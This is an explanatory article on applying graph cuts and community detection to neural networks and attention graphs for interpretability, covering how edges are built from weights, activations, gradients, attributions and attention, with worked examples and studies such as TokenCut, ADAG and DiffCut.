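# Graph-cut methods for dividing neural networks and attention graphs into interpretable components

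## What a graph cut is and why it is applied to neural networks

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points joined by connections of varying strength. A graph cut divides the points into separate groups by removing the connections between the groups. Computer-vision researchers have long used graph cuts to separate the regions of a picture. Since about 2020, a smaller group of researchers has applied the same methods to neural networks, the trained programs behind image recognition and language models, hoping to find parts that a person can study one at a time.

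### The vocabulary of graphs

The points of a graph are its nodes and the joins are its edges. Each edge carries a number, its weight, and throughout this subject a larger weight means a stronger connection or a closer similarity. Take six nodes, A to F, drawn as two triangles side by side. A, B and C form the left triangle and D, E and F the right one, and a single weak edge joins C to D. The affinity matrix is the table that holds the weight for every pair of nodes, with 0 where there is no edge:

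| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The last column gives each node's degree, the total weight of its edges. C's three edges give it a degree of 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. The volume of a set of nodes is the sum of their degrees, so the left triangle has volume 21. This sum counts the weight of an edge inside the set twice, once from each end, and the weight of an edge leaving the set once. The edges inside the triangle have a total weight of 10 and the edge leaving it has weight 1, which gives 2 × 10 + 1 = 21.

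A partition assigns every node to exactly one set, and the sets are the components. (In graph theory, a "connected component" has no edges to the rest of the graph, whereas the components of a cut usually keep a few.) The cut value of a partition is the total weight of the edges between components. Separating the two triangles removes only the edge from C to D, so the cut value is 1. Moving C to the right-hand side would give a cut value of 6, and splitting off E alone would give 5. Of the 31 ways to divide six nodes into two groups, separating the triangles gives the lowest cut value, so it is the minimum cut.

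A cut value is hard to interpret without knowing the graph's total weight. The normalised cut, or n-cut, therefore divides the weight leaving each component by that component's volume and sums the results. The n-cut is 1/21 + 1/19, or about 0.10, for the two triangles, and 5/5 + 5/35, or about 1.14, for separating E from the rest.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network consists of many small computing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. A neuron's output is called its activation, and it changes with the input. Network weights can be negative, but these methods require edge weights that are not, so an analyst who converts network weights into edge weights has to remove the negative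 signs, most often by taking absolute values. In convolutional networks, an older design for images, the usual unit is the channel, a filter that the network applies at every position in the image.

Most current models are transformers, which process an input as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in text, and a patch, or small square of pixels, in an image. An image of 480 by 480 pixels divided into patches of 16 by 16 yields 900 tokens. Attention is the step where the model updates its record of one token with information from the others, in proportions it computes separately for each input. An attention head is one of many units that carry out this step in parallel. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that researchers still use for experiments, has 144 heads in twelve layers.

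### What researchers hope to gain

If a network divides into parts with strong internal connections and weak connections between them, an analyst could inspect each part alone and then combine the findings. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason to want modular networks, because people already understand other engineered systems that way.

Studying neurons one by one, the obvious alternative, has gone badly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, divides the work into three steps: break the network into components, propose what each component does, and check the proposal. The first step is already hard because single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, and whole layers are too coarse.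 Groups of units are the natural next candidate, and a graph cut is one way to propose them. Sparse dictionary learning, which Sharkey and colleagues call the most popular method, trains a second, small network to re-express the activations as a long list of features, but it loses part of the original signal. A graph cut divides the model's own neurons or heads, so it needs no second network, though one neuron may still serve several features.

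*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what success would look like. The researchers divided a graph of neurons from Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open language model, and found a group of six, one in each of six layers, that raises the probability of words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Given the text "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model favours "essential", but with the group's neurons set to zero, its first choice becomes "crucial". Disabling part of a network in this way or another to see what is lost is called ablation. Those six layers hold 86,016 neurons of this type, so finding a group of six with a nameable function greatly reduces what a person has to read.

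### Three claims that are easily confused

The hope bundles together three claims, and authors and readers slide easily from one to the next.

The weakest claim is that the graph divides cleanly, which can be checked by calculation from the edge weights. Filan and colleagues compute the n-cut of a trained network, then shuffle the weights at random within each layer and compute it again. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies, it has structure that the values of its weights alone do not explain. This result is still relative. An earlier version of the same work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), found many such networks but still called them "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

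A clean division of a network does not establish that its parts do different jobs. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) examined this with a hand-crafted example in which the separation between sub-networks could be varied. Specialisation rose with separation on three measures, but only very sparse connections between the sub-networks ensured it. A network with fairly modular wiring could still have almost no division of labour, plausibly because even a few connections can carry all the information one sub-network needs from the other.

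Graphs built from activity raise the same difficulty. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) points out that heads which are active together may be carrying out a function jointly, responding to a common cause upstream, or adding a similar bias that the rest of the network cancels. The clustering looks the same in each case. In one of the models Xu examined, the clusters matched the known types of head about three standard deviations better than a random control did, yet disabling the chosen cluster made the model's predictions slightly better. So the second claim can't be established from the graph alone and needs an intervention on the network.

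The last claim, that a person can understand the jobs, matters most for interpretability, but researchers measure it least. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) define a network as locally specialised to the extent that its parts perform *comprehensible* sub-tasks. They note that judging this directly would require a human in the loop, which does not scale, so they measure two proxies. Importance is how far performance falls without a given group of neurons. Coherence is how consistently the group's neurons respond to the same features of the input. Both are sensible measures, but a group could score well on each and still do something that nobody can put into words.

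A result from GPT-2 falls somewhere between the second and third claims. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, built a graph of the model's 144 heads from the weights alone and obtained five groups. Disabling one group of 30 heads destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to repeat a sequence from earlier in its input, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of the same size. This is strong evidence that the group has a function. But disabling only the five heads in it that earlier methods identify as copying heads destroyed just 60.8%. Wang describes the remaining heads as redundant machinery, which fairly describes their collective effect but does not explain how most of them produce it.

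### Cutting a network and cutting an input

The same mathematics serves two quite different purposes, depending on what the nodes are.

In the first use, the nodes are the network's neurons, channels or attention heads. The edges come either from the trained weights, as in the work of Filan and colleagues, or from a record of which parts tend to be active or influential together over many inputs. Both methods divide the model itself into sets of parts that remain in it whatever the next input is. A graph of weights requires no data, while a graph of joint activity pools thousands or millions of inputs and depends on which ones are chosen.

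In the second use, the nodes are the tokens of a single input, and the graph is called a token graph. The standard example is TokenCut, which finds the main object in a photograph without labels. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery Using Normalized Cut*. TokenCut runs the photograph through a vision transformer, joins patches according to how similar the model's internal representations of them are, and cuts the graph in two. Each photograph gets its own graph. A component is a region of the photograph, such as the patches that cover a dog. It shows how the model groups the contents of that photograph, but not which neurons or heads do the grouping.

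The two kinds of result also need different checks. Anyone can lay a component of patches over the photograph and see whether it covers the dog, but there is no comparable visual check for a set of 30 attention heads, so work on networks relies heavily on ablation. Even for patches, a plausible region does not prove that the similarities behind it come from the picture's content. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) attributes part of these similarities to directions that researchers can identify using images of pure noise. Good results on token graphs are also no evidence that the network that produced the tokens has separable parts.

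### From image segmentation to language models

This work began with image segmentation. In *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*, Shi and Malik (2000) treated each pixel as a node, gave nearby pixels of similar brightness a heavy edge, and cut the graph to find the regions of an image. They introduced the normalised cut because the minimum cut tends to separate small, isolated sets of nodes. The 2020 study of pruned networks applied their criterion to small trained image classifiers, with neurons in place of pixels. The two 2021 papers that replaced it, by Filan and colleagues and by Hod and colleagues, extended the work to large image networks and to the question of function. In 2022, TokenCut applied the criterion to images again, with transformer patches as the nodes. This work continues with *PANC* (2026), which adds prior information to the normalised cut for segmentation without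 training. Work on language models came last. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) looked for groups of modules, and in 2026 Xu and Wang divided graphs of attention heads while Shilov and colleagues divided a graph of neurons. Several of these recent studies use community detection instead of minimising a cut. Community detection is a related family of methods that look for groups with more edge weight inside them than expected by chance. It uses the same graph, has the same aim and shares most of the pitfalls.

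### The order of the work

A graph-cut analysis has five stages: building the graph, cutting it, correcting the result, checking the assumptions, and testing the components. The study by Shilov and colleagues illustrates each stage.

To build their graph, they ran ten million passages of text through the model, recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer for each passage, and joined neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They cut the graph with the Leiden community-detection algorithm at six settings, from coarse to fine, because no single setting suited every behaviour. As corrections, they removed 17 neurons that were influential almost regardless of the text and discarded any group of more than 128 neurons.

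Researchers need to check whether the graph measures what it is meant to measure, and some of this checking has to happen before the cut. The team confirmed that their influence score recovered 61% to 93% of the neurons that other researchers had already linked to arithmetic. They also left out the model's last two layers, where influence was spread over too many neurons for clear groups to emerge.

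The test used another ten million passages and two kinds of ablation. The first disabled a group to see whether the prediction changed. The second disabled everything else of the same type in the chosen layers to see whether the prediction stayed the same. At least one group passed for at least one layer on 10.3% of the new passages.

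## Building a graph from a network's neurons

Before cutting a network, an analyst has to choose the graph's nodes and how to weight its edges. There is little disagreement about the nodes, which are neurons in a fully connected network (where every neuron receives input from all those in the previous layer) and channels in a convolutional one. Edges are harder to define, since an edge can record that one neuron feeds another, that two neurons respond alike, that training changes them together, or that they push the output in the same direction. These definitions may lead to different divisions of the same network.

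### Edges from the weights

The graph that takes the least computation to build uses only the stored weights. Filan and colleagues join neurons in adjacent layers and set each edge to the absolute value of the network weight between them, so the graph doesn't show whether one neuron excites or suppresses another. Input pixels and output units are also nodes. One of their networks for recognising handwritten digits has 784 pixels, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs, which makes 1,818 nodes and 399,872 possible edges, one for each weight. Neurons that lose all their weights in pruning (the removal of small weights) are left out of the graph.

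A heavy edge means that one neuron's activation has a large effect on the next neuron's summed input, not that the two neurons are similar. No edge joins two neurons in the same layer, even if they are identical, so a cut keeps them together only because they connect to the same neighbours.

In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights, called a kernel slice, connects two channels instead of a single weight. Filan and colleagues use the grid's L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, as the edge weight. A 3 by 3 slice with 0.7 in the centre and eight surrounding entries of 0.1 or −0.1 gives an edge weight of 1.5. They also tried the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, and found essentially similar results. For the same slice, it would give about 0.75. Their convolutional graphs contain only the hidden channels and leave out the input and the final fully connected layers.

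Many convolutional networks also apply batch normalisation between layers, which divides each channel's values by their typical spread, σ, and multiplies them by a learned factor, γ. If the slice above feeds a channel with σ = 3 and γ = 0.5, its effective strength is 1.5 ÷ 3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and an edge of 1.5 would overstate the connection sixfold. Filan and colleagues therefore include σ and γ in the edge weights, as do Hod and colleagues.

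Building the weight graph doesn't require running the network, so the graph leaves out everything that depends on data. It also omits the biases, the constants that each neuron adds to its weighted sum of inputs. A neuron with a large negative bias might never activate but would still keep its heavy edges. A corner pixel that is black in every example would also keep its heavy edges, even though it never sends a signal.

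### The ReLU rescaling problem

A worse problem with weight graphs is that two networks that compute exactly the same function can have different edges. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 therefore multiplies its output by 10, and the next layer can undo the change.

Suppose neuron H has an incoming weight of 1 from neuron P, a bias of 1, and an outgoing weight of 5 to neuron Q. If P's activation is 2, H's activation is 1 × 2 + 1 = 3, and H adds 3 × 5 = 15 to Q's sum. Multiplying H's incoming weight and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises H's activation to 30, but H still adds 30 × 0.5 = 15 to Q's sum. H's contribution is also unchanged for every other input, so no test of the network's behaviour could distinguish the two versions.

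| | Edge P–H | Edge H–Q | Minimum cut | Lowest n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 5 | P from H and Q | 1.09 |
| Rescaled | 10 | 0.5 | P and H from Q | 1.02 |

H has changed sides. The normalised cut gives no protection, since it picks the same division as the minimum cut in each row.

Filan and colleagues ran into this when they added a regulariser, a training penalty that favours weights which divide cleanly. Training could lower the penalty by rescaling neurons until many weights were close to zero, without making the network any more modular. Their remedy, given in the appendix, is to rescale each hidden neuron after every training step. They compute x, the square root of the sum of the squares of the neuron's incoming weights and bias. They then multiply the incoming weights and bias by √2/x, and multiply the outgoing weights by x/√2 to compensate. The original H doesn't change,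 because its x is already √2. The rescaled H has an x of 10√2, so the procedure divides its incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiplies its outgoing weight by 10, which restores the weights to 1 and 5.

This makes the graph unique but not necessarily right. The constant √2 is meant to preserve the benefits of a standard weight initialization scheme. A larger constant would be just as consistent and would make the edges into the hidden layers heavier and those into the output layer lighter.

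Filan and colleagues used the normalisation procedure only with the regulariser. Their main measurements use the weights as training left them, so those n-cuts partly reflect the scale each neuron happened to end up with. Comparison with shuffled weights does not isolate the effect of scale, because shuffling destroys any pattern in the scales along with everything else. Batch normalisation removes only half of the problem, since its σ grows in step with a channel's incoming weights and cancels them, but γ can still grow while the next layer's weights shrink. Anyone cutting a weight graph of a ReLU network should probably normalise a copy first, which takes very little computation, and check whether the same components appear.

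### Edges from activations

Hod and colleagues build a second kind of graph from the neurons' activations. They run a validation set, images held back from training, through the network and record every neuron's value for every image. The weight of the edge between two neurons is the square of their Spearman correlation. Spearman correlation compares the ranks of the values, so it equals 1 whenever one neuron's value always rises with the other's, even if the relationship is curved. They prefer it to ordinary correlation because networks are not linear, so there is no reason to expect a straight-line relationship between two neurons.

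Squaring the correlations makes every edge weight non-negative. Correlations of 0.9 and −0.9 both become 0.81, so neurons that respond in opposite ways look as close as neurons that respond together. A correlation of 0.3 shrinks to 0.09. Hod and colleagues use the values before the ReLU, reasoning that how far a neuron falls below zero may be informative about the absence of the feature it detects. After the ReLU, all those values would be zero. For a channel, they first reduce the values from all positions to a single number with the L1 norm.

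Rescaling is no longer a problem, because multiplying a neuron's values by 10 doesn't change their ranks. But a heavy edge now means that two neurons rank the images in a similar or opposite order, whether or not one feeds the other. Two copies of a neuron in the same layer, which have no edge between them in the weight graph, get the heaviest possible edge.

The computation required depends mainly on the number of pairs of nodes. The digit network's 1,818 nodes form about 1.65 million pairs, four times the number of its weights, and nearly every pair has some correlation. The 86,016 neurons in six layers of Llama would form 3.7 billion pairs, but Shilov and colleagues avoided most of them by recording only the most influential neurons. Working on one layer at a time also limits the graph's size. Hod and colleagues tried both a graph of the whole network and a separate graph for each layer,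 built from its connections with the adjacent layers.

### Edges from gradients

Each weight in a network has a gradient, which measures how fast the network's error would change if the weight changed. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, assume that weights that change together during training probably belong to the same circuit. For a single layer, they build a table with a row for each input neuron and a column for each output neuron, where each entry is an average cosine similarity of gradients. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The paper does not specify which gradients it compares for each entry or how it handles negative values.

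A single layer forms a bipartite graph, in which edges run only between two sets of nodes, here the inputs and the outputs. For 64 inputs and 64 outputs, a full affinity matrix would have 128 rows and 128 columns, and half of its entries would always be zero. Golechha and colleagues therefore use a bipartite version of spectral clustering, which places strongly connected nodes close together in a space and then groups them by position. They divide each entry in the 64 by 64 table of input-output affinities by the square roots of its row total and its column total. A singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into its strongest patterns, then gives coordinates for the inputs and the outputs. Finally, the k-means algorithm divides each set into k groups around k centres.

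The published algorithm runs k-means separately on inputs and outputs and has no step for matching the two sets of groups. The score is the share of the layer's squared weights that stays inside a group, so it depends on which input group is paired with which output group. Without matching, a good division could score no better than chance. With two groups, where chance gives 0.5, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, reached only 0.6. Gradient edges did somewhat better than weight edges, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers trained networks to be modular, and they used arbitrary groups from then on.

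Building a gradient graph requires data, a loss function, and a backward pass for each batch of examples. The edges reflect what the network was still learning when the gradients were collected, which may have little to do with how the finished network processes an input.

### Edges from contributions to an output

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at one particular output. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds such graphs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The nodes are the tokens of the prompt, neurons, and candidates for the next token, each of which has a score called a logit. *ADAG* estimates a neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change this estimate, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor by which the activation grows. The method traces back from the sum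 of the five highest logits and keeps the neurons that contribute more than 0.5% of it.

To make the contributions tractable, Arora and colleagues block gradients through the part of attention that determines which tokens the model draws on. The estimate therefore omits any effect a neuron has by redirecting attention, even if that effect is why the neuron matters.

Earlier researchers sorted the nodes of these graphs into groups, or supernodes, largely by hand. ADAG automates the sorting by building a second graph, whose edges measure how similar two neurons' roles are, rather than cutting the attribution graph itself. For each prompt, each neuron has an attribution profile made up of two lists. The first gives the share of its activation that comes from each token, and the second gives the amount it adds to or subtracts from each candidate output. The first list is needed because nearby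 text explains most neurons' activations poorly. In a random sample, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the model's first three layers.

For each prompt, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of two neurons' first lists and of their second lists, sets negative values to zero, and combines the results, a and b, using their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). The harmonic mean is high only if both values are high. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.32, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. If two neurons respond to the same tokens (0.8) but push the output in opposite directions (−0.6), the result is 0, while an ordinary average of the original similarities would give 0.1. The final edge weight is the average over the prompts in which both neurons passed the 0.5% threshold, so a pair that passed together in only one prompt out of a hundred can have as heavy an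 edge as a pair that did so in all of them.

Arora and colleagues introduce a new similarity measure but divide the graph with ordinary spectral clustering, although they call their clustering algorithm novel. The method computes the eigenvectors for the k smallest eigenvalues of the normalised graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the affinities and the degrees, then runs k-means on the coordinates those eigenvectors provide. The researchers chose k by hand, using 64 for a set of questions about state capitals and 20 for a set of prompts that elicit harmful medical advice.

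They also compared alternative methods on the capitals questions. With 64 groups and the normalised Laplacian, the standard deviation of the group sizes was 0.39 times their mean, and almost no pairs of neurons within a group had wholly opposite effects on the output. With the unnormalised Laplacian, the standard deviation was 3.05 times the mean, and 11.7% of pairs had wholly opposite effects. Running k-means directly on the profiles gave 4.16 times and 10.3%. Even the chosen method had a silhouette score of only 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures separation, so the groups are not sharply separated. They still affect the output. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gives Austin a probability of 96.5%, which falls to 52.7% when the researchers set the group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero.

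### Grouping by causes and grouping by effects

ADAG's two lists correspond to describing a neuron by what drives it and by its effects. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether these two descriptions produce the same groups of neurons. They trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, using 30 regularisation settings. They discarded 21 networks with accuracy below 80% and analysed the remaining 249, along with 500 untrained networks for comparison.

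For every pair of units in a layer, they computed four measures of similarity. Two look upstream, towards the input:

- covariance, the extent to which the two activations rise and fall together over the test images;
- input sensitivity, the extent to which changes to the same pixels move both units.

The other two look downstream:

- output sensitivity, the extent to which the two units move the same outputs;
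- the loss Hessian, the extent to which the effect of one unit on the network's error depends on the value of the other.

Lange and colleagues calculated each measure in a raw form and in a form normalised for the scale of the units, making eight in all. Rescaling a unit distorts the raw forms in opposite directions. Multiplying a unit by 10 multiplies its raw covariance with every other unit by 10 but divides its raw output sensitivity by 10. They found the groups by maximising modularity, the standard score in community detection, so their method was not strictly a graph cut. They then compared groupings of the same layer using a score from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

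Groups from upstream measures usually resembled each other, and so did groups from downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. The researchers had expected all eight measures to agree broadly. However, upstream measures barely agreed with each other when regularisation was weak, and a strong L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, produced moderate agreement between upstream measures and the raw downstream ones. Normalising mattered much less than the choice between upstream and downstream. The paper shows the agreement as a coloured chart without numbers, so it is hard to say exactly how little the two families agreed.

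The gap between the families already existed in the untrained networks, and training narrowed it slightly, so at least part of it comes from the measures themselves, whatever the network has learned. These networks are also tiny, and Lange and colleagues concede that digit recognition may have no meaningfully modular solution. The families might agree more in larger networks trained on richer tasks. However, the one hint from a language model suggests otherwise, as Arora and colleagues often saw neurons in Llama with similar inputs but opposing effects on the output.

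This makes a single true partition seem unlikely. If two units respond to the same stroke of a digit but one favours "7" and the other "1", grouping by causes puts them together, while grouping by effects separates them. A better algorithm can't settle which grouping is correct, so the analyst has to choose the question first. Upstream edges are suited to finding which neurons detect a feature, and downstream edges are needed for choosing a group to disable. ADAG's harmonic mean requires agreement on both, which is a reasonable compromise but splits groups that either criterion alone would keep whole.

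Even a well-defined group in an activation graph may be a set of redundant units rather than a component with its own function. Lange and colleagues found that dropout, a training method that switches off units at random, raised modularity more than any other form of regularisation they tried. They attribute the rise to redundancy, with units in a group becoming so similar that one can replace another.

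| Edge type | Data needed | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | None | Direct connections between adjacent layers | Biases, actual inputs; changes under ReLU rescaling |
| Activation | A validation set | Neurons that respond alike or oppositely | Whether either neuron affects the other or the output |
| Gradient | Examples with a measure of error | Weights that training changes together | How the finished network handles an input |
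| Attribution (ADAG) | A chosen set of prompts | Neurons with the same sources and the same effects on the output | Behaviour on other prompts; effects through where attention is directed |

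## Building a graph from attention and token features

When the nodes of a graph are tokens, the edge weights can come from the model's attention heads, each of which computes how much each token draws on the others. The head derives three lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with every available key, turns the results into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. An analyst can use the proportions as edge weights or calculate weights by comparing the tokens' queries, keys or values. Most work on images compares these lists, largely because the proportions make an awkward affinity matrix.

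### Averaging attention with its transpose

Suppose a head in a language model processes the tokens "She reads books" and produces these proportions, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it attends to:

| | She | reads | books |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| reads | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| books | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The zeros in the upper right come from the causal mask, which stops tokens in GPT-style language models from attending to later ones. An ordinary graph cut needs a symmetric table, with the same weight from "books" to "She" as from "She" to "books". The usual remedy is to average the matrix with its transpose, which is the same table with rows and columns exchanged:

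| | She | reads | books | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.65 |
| reads | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| books | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Averaging the two directions preserves the total weight of 3 and the combined attention between each pair, but loses the direction. Under a causal mask, the direction can be recovered from the word order, since attention always runs from the later token to the earlier one. In an image model, where attention runs both ways, it can't be recovered, because a pair with 0.6 in one direction and 0 in the other gets the same edge weight, 0.3, as a pair with 0.3 in each.

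The rows also no longer sum to one. A token's degree is now half the attention it gives plus half the attention it receives, so the degrees differ threefold even though every token gives the same total attention.

The diagonal, which holds each token's attention to itself, can change which normalised cut is lowest. No cut can remove an edge from a token to itself, but the edge still adds to the volume that the normalised cut divides by. With the diagonal included, the lowest normalised cut in the example is 0.85 and separates "reads" from the other two tokens. With the diagonal set to zero, the lowest is 1.39 and separates "books". The plain graph Laplacian isn't affected, because subtracting the affinity matrix from the degree matrix cancels each token's attention to itself.

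Several recent studies of language models build one such graph per layer by combining the heads. *Spectral Archaeology* (2026) weights each head by its total attention, but this has no effect in a standard transformer because, as *Geometry of Reason* (2026) notes, every head's total equals the number of tokens. *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) takes a plain average over the heads of Llama-3-8B to look for signs of hallucination. These studies summarise each graph by the eigenvalues of its Laplacian, which measure how well connected the tokens are overall. The usefulness of these eigenvalues as a summary is not evidence that the tokens fall into meaningful groups.

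### The bias toward early tokens

"She" has the highest degree partly because of the mask. Even if every token spread its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to, the degrees would be 1.42, 0.92 and 0.67, because the first token can receive attention from all three tokens and the last only from itself. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) warn of the same bias in the flow methods described below, and advise normalising by the range of tokens each position can attend to.

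One simple way to do this is to multiply each row by the number of tokens available to it, so that evenly spread attention gives every pair the same edge weight. In the example, the weight between "She" and "reads" becomes 0.70 and the weight between "She" and "books" becomes 0.90, which changes which edge is heaviest. The correction doesn't remove attention sinks, which are tokens that receive heavy attention whatever their content.

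### Random walks and attention footprints

An analyst can avoid averaging by treating the attention matrix as a random walk. Each row sums to one, so its entries can be used as transition probabilities. A walker on "books" moves to "She" with probability 0.6, moves to "reads" with probability 0.3, and stays put with probability 0.1. A component is then a set of tokens that the walker rarely leaves. On a symmetric graph, this criterion is the same as the normalised cut, because each term of the cut is the probability of leaving a component in one step. On a directed graph, the walker's long-run distribution over the tokens replaces their degrees.

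*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) applies the random-walk view to image segmentation and reports that patches from similar regions form sets in which the walk tends to stay. Under a causal mask, the method fails unless it is modified. The first token, "She", attends only to itself, so a walk that reaches it never leaves, and all the probability in the long-run distribution ends up there. Occasional random jumps to other tokens would prevent this.

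The other alternative is to compare the rows of the attention matrix, which gives a heavy edge to two tokens that attend to the same tokens, whether or not they attend to each other. In the example, the rows for "reads" and "books" have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although the edge between these tokens was the lightest in the averaged table. The similarities are already symmetric. However, every row has most of its weight on "She", so even the least similar pair scores 0.88.

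In *Credit Where It's Due*, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this kind of graph to train Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models that accept images and text. The models learn to solve problems that include diagrams through reinforcement learning, which normally gives every token in a written solution the same credit or blame for the final answer. Jiao and colleagues wanted to give more of that credit or blame to the tokens that draw on the image. They average the attention over heads and layers, then divide each column by an estimate of how much attention that position attracts regardless of content. Each token's row in the resulting matrix is its "footprint". They join tokens whose footprints have a cosine similarity above a threshold and cut the graph with METIS, a standard program that divides a graph into a set number of roughly equal parts while keeping the cut value low. The number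 of parts grows in proportion to the length of the solution. Each part then receives credit according to its share of the total attention to the image.

On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, equal credit gave an accuracy of 41.48%. Weighting each token by its own attention to the image gave 42.35%, and using the METIS groups raised this to 43.18%. Cleaning up the groups and spreading their influence to nearby tokens brought it to 44.60%. The column correction had a larger effect. In a separate test, removing it lowered accuracy from 37.50% to 34.20%, below the 35.10% from equal credit.

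The grouping itself therefore added 0.83 points over using no groups. The comparison did not include random groups of the same size, so the gain might come from sharing a noisy score among neighbouring tokens, however the neighbours are chosen. Jiao and colleagues also report that only about 15% of tokens connect strongly to the image, but they define a strong connection as one in the top 15%, so the figure reflects their definition rather than the model. Their training method may well work, but that gives little reason to think that the groups correspond to steps of reasoning.

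### TokenCut: cutting a graph of keys

TokenCut, the object-finding method of Wang and colleagues, takes its edges from token features. It uses DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, and reads the keys of the patches in the last layer. Comparing keys with keys gives a symmetric table, so nothing needs averaging. The steps are:

1. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of keys.
2. Set the edge to 1 if the similarity is at least 0.2, and to 0.00001 otherwise.
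3. Compute the second eigenvector of the normalised cut problem, which gives one number per patch and similar numbers to strongly linked patches.
4. Split the patches at the average of those numbers.
5. Take as foreground the side that contains the number with the largest absolute value.
6. Keep the unbroken region around that patch and draw a box around it.

The threshold discards most of the information in the similarities. Values of 0.21 and 0.95 both become 1, while 0.19 becomes nearly 0. The weak edges serve only to keep the graph connected. In a photograph of 900 patches, the weak edges of one patch add up to less than a hundredth of a single full edge.

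Choosing the foreground is the least obvious step. Wang and colleagues reason that a salient object connects less strongly to the rest of the picture, so its patches have lower degrees and larger eigenvector entries in magnitude. Their rule therefore picks the group with the largest entry. Take an idealised photograph with 100 object patches and 800 background patches, where each group links fully within itself and hardly at all to the other. The volumes are about 100 × 100 = 10,000 and 800 × 800 = 640,000. Because the entries weighted by degree must sum to zero, the object's entries are about 64 times as large in magnitude as the background's, and the rule picks the object.

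If the object filled 540 of the 900 patches, the background's entries would be 2.25 times larger and the rule would return the background. In real photographs, a large object whose parts look different from one another can still have lower degrees than a uniform sky. But the rule assumes that the object is the less connected side, and the cut itself doesn't indicate which side is the object.

The standard score for this task is the percentage of images in which the predicted box overlaps a real object well enough. Wang and colleagues compared TokenCut with LOST, an earlier method that also builds a graph from DINO features but grows a region outwards from a patch with a low degree instead of cutting the graph:

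| Image collection | LOST | TokenCut | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07 | 61.9 | 68.8 | 6.9 |
| VOC12 | 64.0 | 72.1 | 8.1 |
| COCO20K | 50.7 | 58.8 | 8.1 |

A method that uses DINO's attention map directly scored only 45.8, 46.2 and 42.1. These were strong results in 2022, but they depend on DINO's features, and the same approach fails on some newer models.

An extended version of the work, *TokenCut* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022), handles video by computing a second set of features from the movement between frames. It averages the similarity in appearance with the similarity in motion before applying the threshold. Two patches with similarities of 0.5 in appearance and −0.2 in motion average 0.15, which is below the threshold, so no edge connects them. An analyst can easily add a new source of information to an affinity matrix this way, but the choice to weight the sources equally affects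 the cut.

### Soft thresholds in DiffCut

A hard threshold makes a patch with a similarity of 0.25 as good a neighbour as one with 0.95. Couairon, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *DiffCut*, instead raise each cosine similarity to the tenth power, which leaves the order of positive similarities intact but shrinks the small ones to almost nothing:

| Similarity | TokenCut edge | DiffCut edge |
|---|---|---|
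| 0.95 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.001 |
| −0.90 | 0.00001 | 0.35 |

In the last row, two patches with nearly opposite features get the same edge weight as two patches with a similarity of 0.90, because the power is even. Strongly negative similarities may be rare in these features, but anyone applying the formula to another model should check for them or set negative values to zero first.

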